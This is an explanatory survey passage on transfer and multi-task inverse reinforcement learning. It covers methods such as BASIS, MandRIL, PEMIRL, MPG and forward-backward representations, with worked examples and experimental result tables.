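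Suppose a red fruit and an orange fruit are equally far away, so ψ is (0.9, 0) for heading towards the red one and (0, 0.9) for heading towards the orange one. If the expert heads for the red fruit 80% of the time, then 0.9 × (w_red − w_orange) = ln 4, so w_red is about 1.54 higher than w_orange.

The learner still has to adjust ψ because successor features depend on the policy. The pre-trained ψ reflects how the agent behaved on the training tasks, and the new expert may behave differently.

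### Fruit-picking and driving

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a grid world with coloured fruit and in two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout. Each training task in the grid world rewarded one type of fruit, while the test expert preferred red fruit 80% of the time, orange 20%, and never green. The driving rewards depended on speed, lane and distance to the car in front, and the test expert had a combination of preferences not seen in training.

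With less than a third of the demonstrations, BASIS surpassed the final performance of three baselines: IQ-Learn, inverse Q-learning (an IRL method), and the same network pre-trained on demonstrations instead of known rewards. On the highway, where the expert preferred the left lane, BASIS kept to that lane 80% of the time and IQ-Learn 60%. The other two baselines showed almost no lane preference.

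The learned rewards were also more accurate. In fruit-picking, BASIS had a lower squared reward error after 100 demonstrations than the baselines had after 1,000. In the driving tasks, one demonstration was enough for it to beat them. But even with 10,000 demonstrations in fruit-picking, BASIS still achieved a return 15 below the expert's 40.

Two of the baselines had no pre-training, so the comparison mixes the benefits of pre-training and successor features. Abdulhai and colleagues separated them by removing one at a time. Without pre-training, the method matched or beat all three baselines in fruit-picking and on the highway, so part of the gain comes from the parameterisation. This version did poorly on the roundabout, where a version with pre-training but no successor features beat two of the baselines. The full method did better than either reduced version.

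The scores come from the policy that BASIS learns along with the reward, in environments with the same dynamics as the training tasks. The experiments don't show whether a new policy trained on the finished reward would do equally well. The designer must also come up with training tasks relevant to what the expert wants, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge as the method's main limitation.

### Meta-learning a starting reward

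Sometimes earlier tasks have demonstrations but no known rewards. A simple approach is to train one reward network on all the demonstrations and fine-tune it on the new task. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) found that this worked worse than starting from random weights. A network that explains the average task reasonably well may be a poor starting point for learning any particular one.

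Their method, MandRIL, chooses the starting weights θ according to how well the reward works after fine-tuning:

1. Take a training task and divide its demonstrations into two sets, A and B.
2. Update the weights on set A: θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the maximum entropy loss on A).
3. Compute the loss of θ′ on set B.
4. Change θ to reduce this loss across many tasks, and repeat.

This is meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. The fourth step has to differentiate through the second, including how the expected visits change with the reward.

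An example with a single weight θ shows the difference. Suppose the loss for each task is ½c(θ − w*)², where w* is the best weight for that task. A "steep" task has c = 1.8 and w* = 0, and a "shallow" task has c = 0.2 and w* = 1. Each new task allows one update with α = 0.5.

| Starting weight | After one update on the steep task (best: 0) | After one update on the shallow task (best: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
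| 0.1, which minimises the average loss before the update | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.9, which minimises the average loss after the update | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Ordinary pre-training starts near the solution to the steep task, even though one update would have corrected almost any error on that task. Meta-learning instead starts near the solution to the shallow task, where the demonstrations can barely change the parameters.

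Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses, using 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The reward network received first-person images with an object label for every pixel. The robot had to navigate to a target or pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. The table shows success rates in houses not used in training.

| Method | Pick and carry | Navigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
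| MandRIL | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Reward network from random weights | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then fine-tuning | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before fine-tuning | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| Copying the expert's actions | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The advantage is modest in navigation and clearer in the harder task. The paper reports a combined success rate of 82.6% for MandRIL, but its two separate rates imply about 80%. Starting from random weights was a strong alternative because the learner could see images from everywhere in the house, about 2,258 on average. In a simpler navigation task, random starting weights performed as well once the learner had 20 demonstrations.

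Stopping after a few updates keeps the reward weights close to their starting values θ, much as a penalty on distance from θ would. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret θ as the centre of a prior over rewards, though this is only a rough approximation for a deep network. Their method also needs known dynamics, because it solves the decision process exactly at each update.

### A task code from one demonstration

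Another option is to keep the reward network's weights fixed and give it a description of the task as an extra input. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called PEMIRL. One network maps a demonstration τ to a short code m, and the reward network computes r(s, a, m). In a navigation task, for example, m could represent the goal's position.

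PEMIRL does not require the training demonstrations to be labelled or sorted by task. Without labels, however, the reward network could learn one average reward that does not depend on the code. PEMIRL therefore adds to the AIRL objective a term that is larger when the code can be recovered from the behaviour the reward produces.

Yu and colleagues showed the learner one demonstration of an unseen task, then changed the dynamics and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. As in the earlier AIRL tests, they moved a barrier in a maze and disabled two legs of a simulated ant.

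| Method | Maze | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| PEMIRL's old policy, reused | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The reward transferred much better than the policy, although the ant reached less than half of the expert's score. AIRL is a weak baseline here because it had no task code and learned an average over all the goals. PEMIRL builds on AIRL, and earlier studies of AIRL on moved-wall mazes had conflicting results, so a replication would be useful.

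### Known rewards or many demonstrations

Known rewards are easy to use if the earlier tasks run in a simulator, since the agent can generate its own experience. Demonstrations can come from places that nobody can simulate, but collecting them takes people's time. The agent may also be unable to practise in the environments of the earlier tasks. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot. There may be recordings of cleaning in many furnished rooms, but rebuilding all those rooms would be hard.

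Their method, MPG, needs the old demonstrations but practises only in the new task's environment. Its reward has two parts:

r = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

A classifier trained on all the tasks outputs d, the probability that an action fits the task in a given demonstration. The function p estimates how many steps the agent is from a state that the expert visited. When the agent strays from such states, the p terms guide it back towards them. These terms are a form of shaping when there is no discounting. On maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks, MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best baseline for each task.

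| Method | Data from earlier tasks | Access to environments | Data from the new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASIS | known rewards | a simulator for pre-training | demonstrations |
| MandRIL | demonstrations sorted by task | known dynamics for every task | a few demonstrations |
| PEMIRL | unsorted demonstrations | a simulator for pre-training | one demonstration |
| MPG | demonstrations sorted by task | the new task's environment | a few demonstrations |

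### Pooling the choices of many people

On a transport network or a streaming service, thousands of people act in the same environment with different rewards, and each visits only a few of the possible states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes filling the gaps in one person's data with other people's choices.

They write person i's preference for action a over a reference action a₀ as a log-odds, and assume that

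log π_i(a | s) − log π_i(a₀ | s) = w_i · φ(s, a)

where everyone shares the same k features φ. The matrix of log-odds, with one row per person, then has rank at most k. Shehab and colleagues' earlier low-rank method made a similar assumption about rewards. Tran and colleagues make it about choices, which they can check against data. Linear rewards on shared features would not guarantee it, because the optimal policy is a non-linear function of the reward.

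Suppose k = 1 and commuters choose between a train and a bus. By day, Ana's log-odds of taking the train are 1.0 and Ben's are 0.5. At night Ana's are 2.0, but Ben has never travelled at night. Ben's log-odds are half of Ana's by day, so the model predicts that they are also half of hers at night, which gives 1.0, or a 73% chance of taking the train.

With k = 2, Ana's choices at night would not be enough. The people observed in each state must have preferences that together cover every hidden dimension, so even a thousand night travellers would not be enough if their tastes were identical. When Tran and colleagues removed the choices most informative about one dimension, the error grew mainly in that dimension. Removing the same number of other choices did not have the same effect.

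The method turns choices into rewards using the same kind of normalisation as GenPQR. Because the calculation is nearly linear, the slow regressions are run once for each of the k features instead of once for each person. In experiments, computing time grew only as N^0.21 for N people. On a highway task with 128 people, the method was about 13 times as fast as fitting GenPQR separately to each person.

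The theory also bounds the regret, the value lost by planning with the learned reward in a new environment. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how the two environments differ, the bound is proportional to

√(k / n) / c₀

where n is the number of recorded choices and c₀ measures how well they cover the hidden dimensions. Halving the bound takes four times as many choices. If some dimension has no coverage in some state, c₀ is 0 and there is no guarantee. The theorem also assumes a finite environment, a correct normalisation, exact low rank and known new dynamics. It applies to an exact version of the method, while the experiments use a faster approximation that changed the rewards little in the paper's own comparison.

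The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person never visited but others did. There were 128 simulated people with 500 choices each. The clustering method assigns people to four groups.

| Environment | Low-rank method | Clustering | Separate GenPQR fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Grid with four rooms | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
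| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommendation task, by suppressing each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into states they had rarely visited. For every additional 10 percentage points of time in unvisited states, the return fell by 17.1 points with IQ-Learn and 17.6 with separate GenPQR fits, but did not clearly fall with the low-rank method. The simulated rewards had only four hidden dimensions, which suits the low-rank method, and the study did not include a test on real people's behaviour.

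### Learning to read rewards from behaviour

All these IRL methods assume that the expert roughly tries to maximise the reward, but people also point, gesture and make systematic mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by collecting behaviour for many tasks with known rewards and training a network to predict the reward of any state s from a set of trajectories. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

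With unlimited data, the prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that is optimal for this average also has the highest expected true return, because returns are sums of rewards. If a gesture means "left bay" 70% of the time and "right bay" 30%, and the correct bay gives a reward of 1, the predicted rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. The robot goes left, which is the best choice given the gesture. However, the averages do not show whether the robot could ask the person for clarification, or how bad the worst outcome would be.

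The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, training that finds the global minimum, and labelled states from the whole environment. It also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If people start to gesture differently, the guarantee no longer applies.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. New policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means no progress. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and imitation methods scored 0 or less.

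The training data for this result covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. The next table shows the effect of using less data. In these tests, the arm circled a wrong position during the demonstrations.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Pick and place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
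| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. A new policy sometimes reached an unlabelled region where the network predicted too high a reward, and stayed there. The labelled states don't have to come from the demonstrations, so a designer can choose them to cover the states a new policy might explore. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for states that the policy visits during training.

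### A reward outside the span of the features

Pre-trained features can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features. Barreto and colleagues show that the rewards of the earlier tasks can serve as the features without losing any expressiveness. These features can represent a new reward if and only if it is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For example, training tasks that reward red, orange and green fruit separately cover any mixture of the three colours, including the expert's reward in the BASIS test, but not a preference for ripe fruit.

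A missing feature can also distort the other weights. Suppose paving and ice were interchangeable in every earlier task, so the frozen features are identical for both. The new expert's reward is −1 for each paved cell and −4 for each icy one. The expert chooses between a route with four paved cells and one with two icy cells. Without discounting, the totals are −4 and −8, so a maximum entropy expert takes the paved route 98% of the time.

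The learner has to give both terrains the same reward x. The routes then total 4x and 2x, and the model matches the expert only if 4x − 2x = 4, so x = 2. The fit is perfect, but paving now has a positive reward, and a robot trained on this reward would take the longest route it could find. A choice between two paved cells and four would reveal the problem, because the expert takes the shorter route 88% of the time, while the model predicts 2%. Varied demonstrations therefore help to detect that a feature is missing, even when they can't supply it.

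A learner that can observe the rewards is in a better position. As Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) explain in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, it can find the closest reward in the span by least squares:

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

With equal numbers of paved and icy cells, this gives −2.5 for both terrains, which is the wrong value for each but has the right sign.

Barreto and colleagues bound the loss from planning with such an approximation. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the approximation in the span, r_j the reward of the most similar earlier task, and ε the largest error in the estimated values. If the agent combines its old policies as described earlier, it loses at most

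2 / (1 − γ) × (‖r − r̂‖ + ‖r̂ − r_j‖ + ε)

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference over all states and actions. In the ice example, ‖r − r̂‖ is 1.5, so with γ = 0.9 this term alone contributes 30. No policy could lose more than 40 with rewards between −4 and 0, so the guarantee is weak. It does show that the possible loss shrinks as the features come closer to representing the true reward.

The bound assumes unchanged dynamics. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends it to environments where the dynamics also change, adding two terms for the mismatch between the old and new dynamics.

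### One representation for every reward

A designer might try to avoid the problem by learning features that work for any reward. Forward–backward (FB) learning, a popular attempt at this, uses recorded behaviour without rewards to learn two functions, F and B, whose product approximates how often a policy will visit each state–action pair in the future. Given a reward r, the agent averages B(s, a) × r(s, a) over the data to get a code z, then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

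Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this can be exact for all rewards only if the code has at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs. An environment with 16 states and 4 actions needs 64 dimensions, as many as a full table of rewards has entries. Continuous environments would need infinitely many.

With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. If B averages a reward away, the reward's code is 0 and the agent predicts a value of 0 for every action. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 makes the true values 1,000 times as large but leaves the predictions at 0. A compact representation can't capture every reward accurately, so it is useful only if it captures the ones people are likely to have.

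FB learning is also hard to train because the representation and the policy depend on each other. When Zheng and colleagues tested it in an environment with only three states and three actions, the error in the predicted visits was still about 0.04 after 100,000 updates. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the representation for one fixed policy, the one that produced the data, and then improves on that policy once. Its errors fell below one millionth within 40,000 updates, although its target was easier to learn.

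On ten groups of simulated control tasks, one-step FB scored about 1.4 times as high as FB on average. It scored 645 to FB's 246 on a four-legged robot, but 379 to FB's 400 on a two-legged walker. The agent received the reward directly in all of these tests. In IRL it would have to infer the reward from demonstrations, so the ambiguity of the demonstrations would limit its performance as well as the representation.
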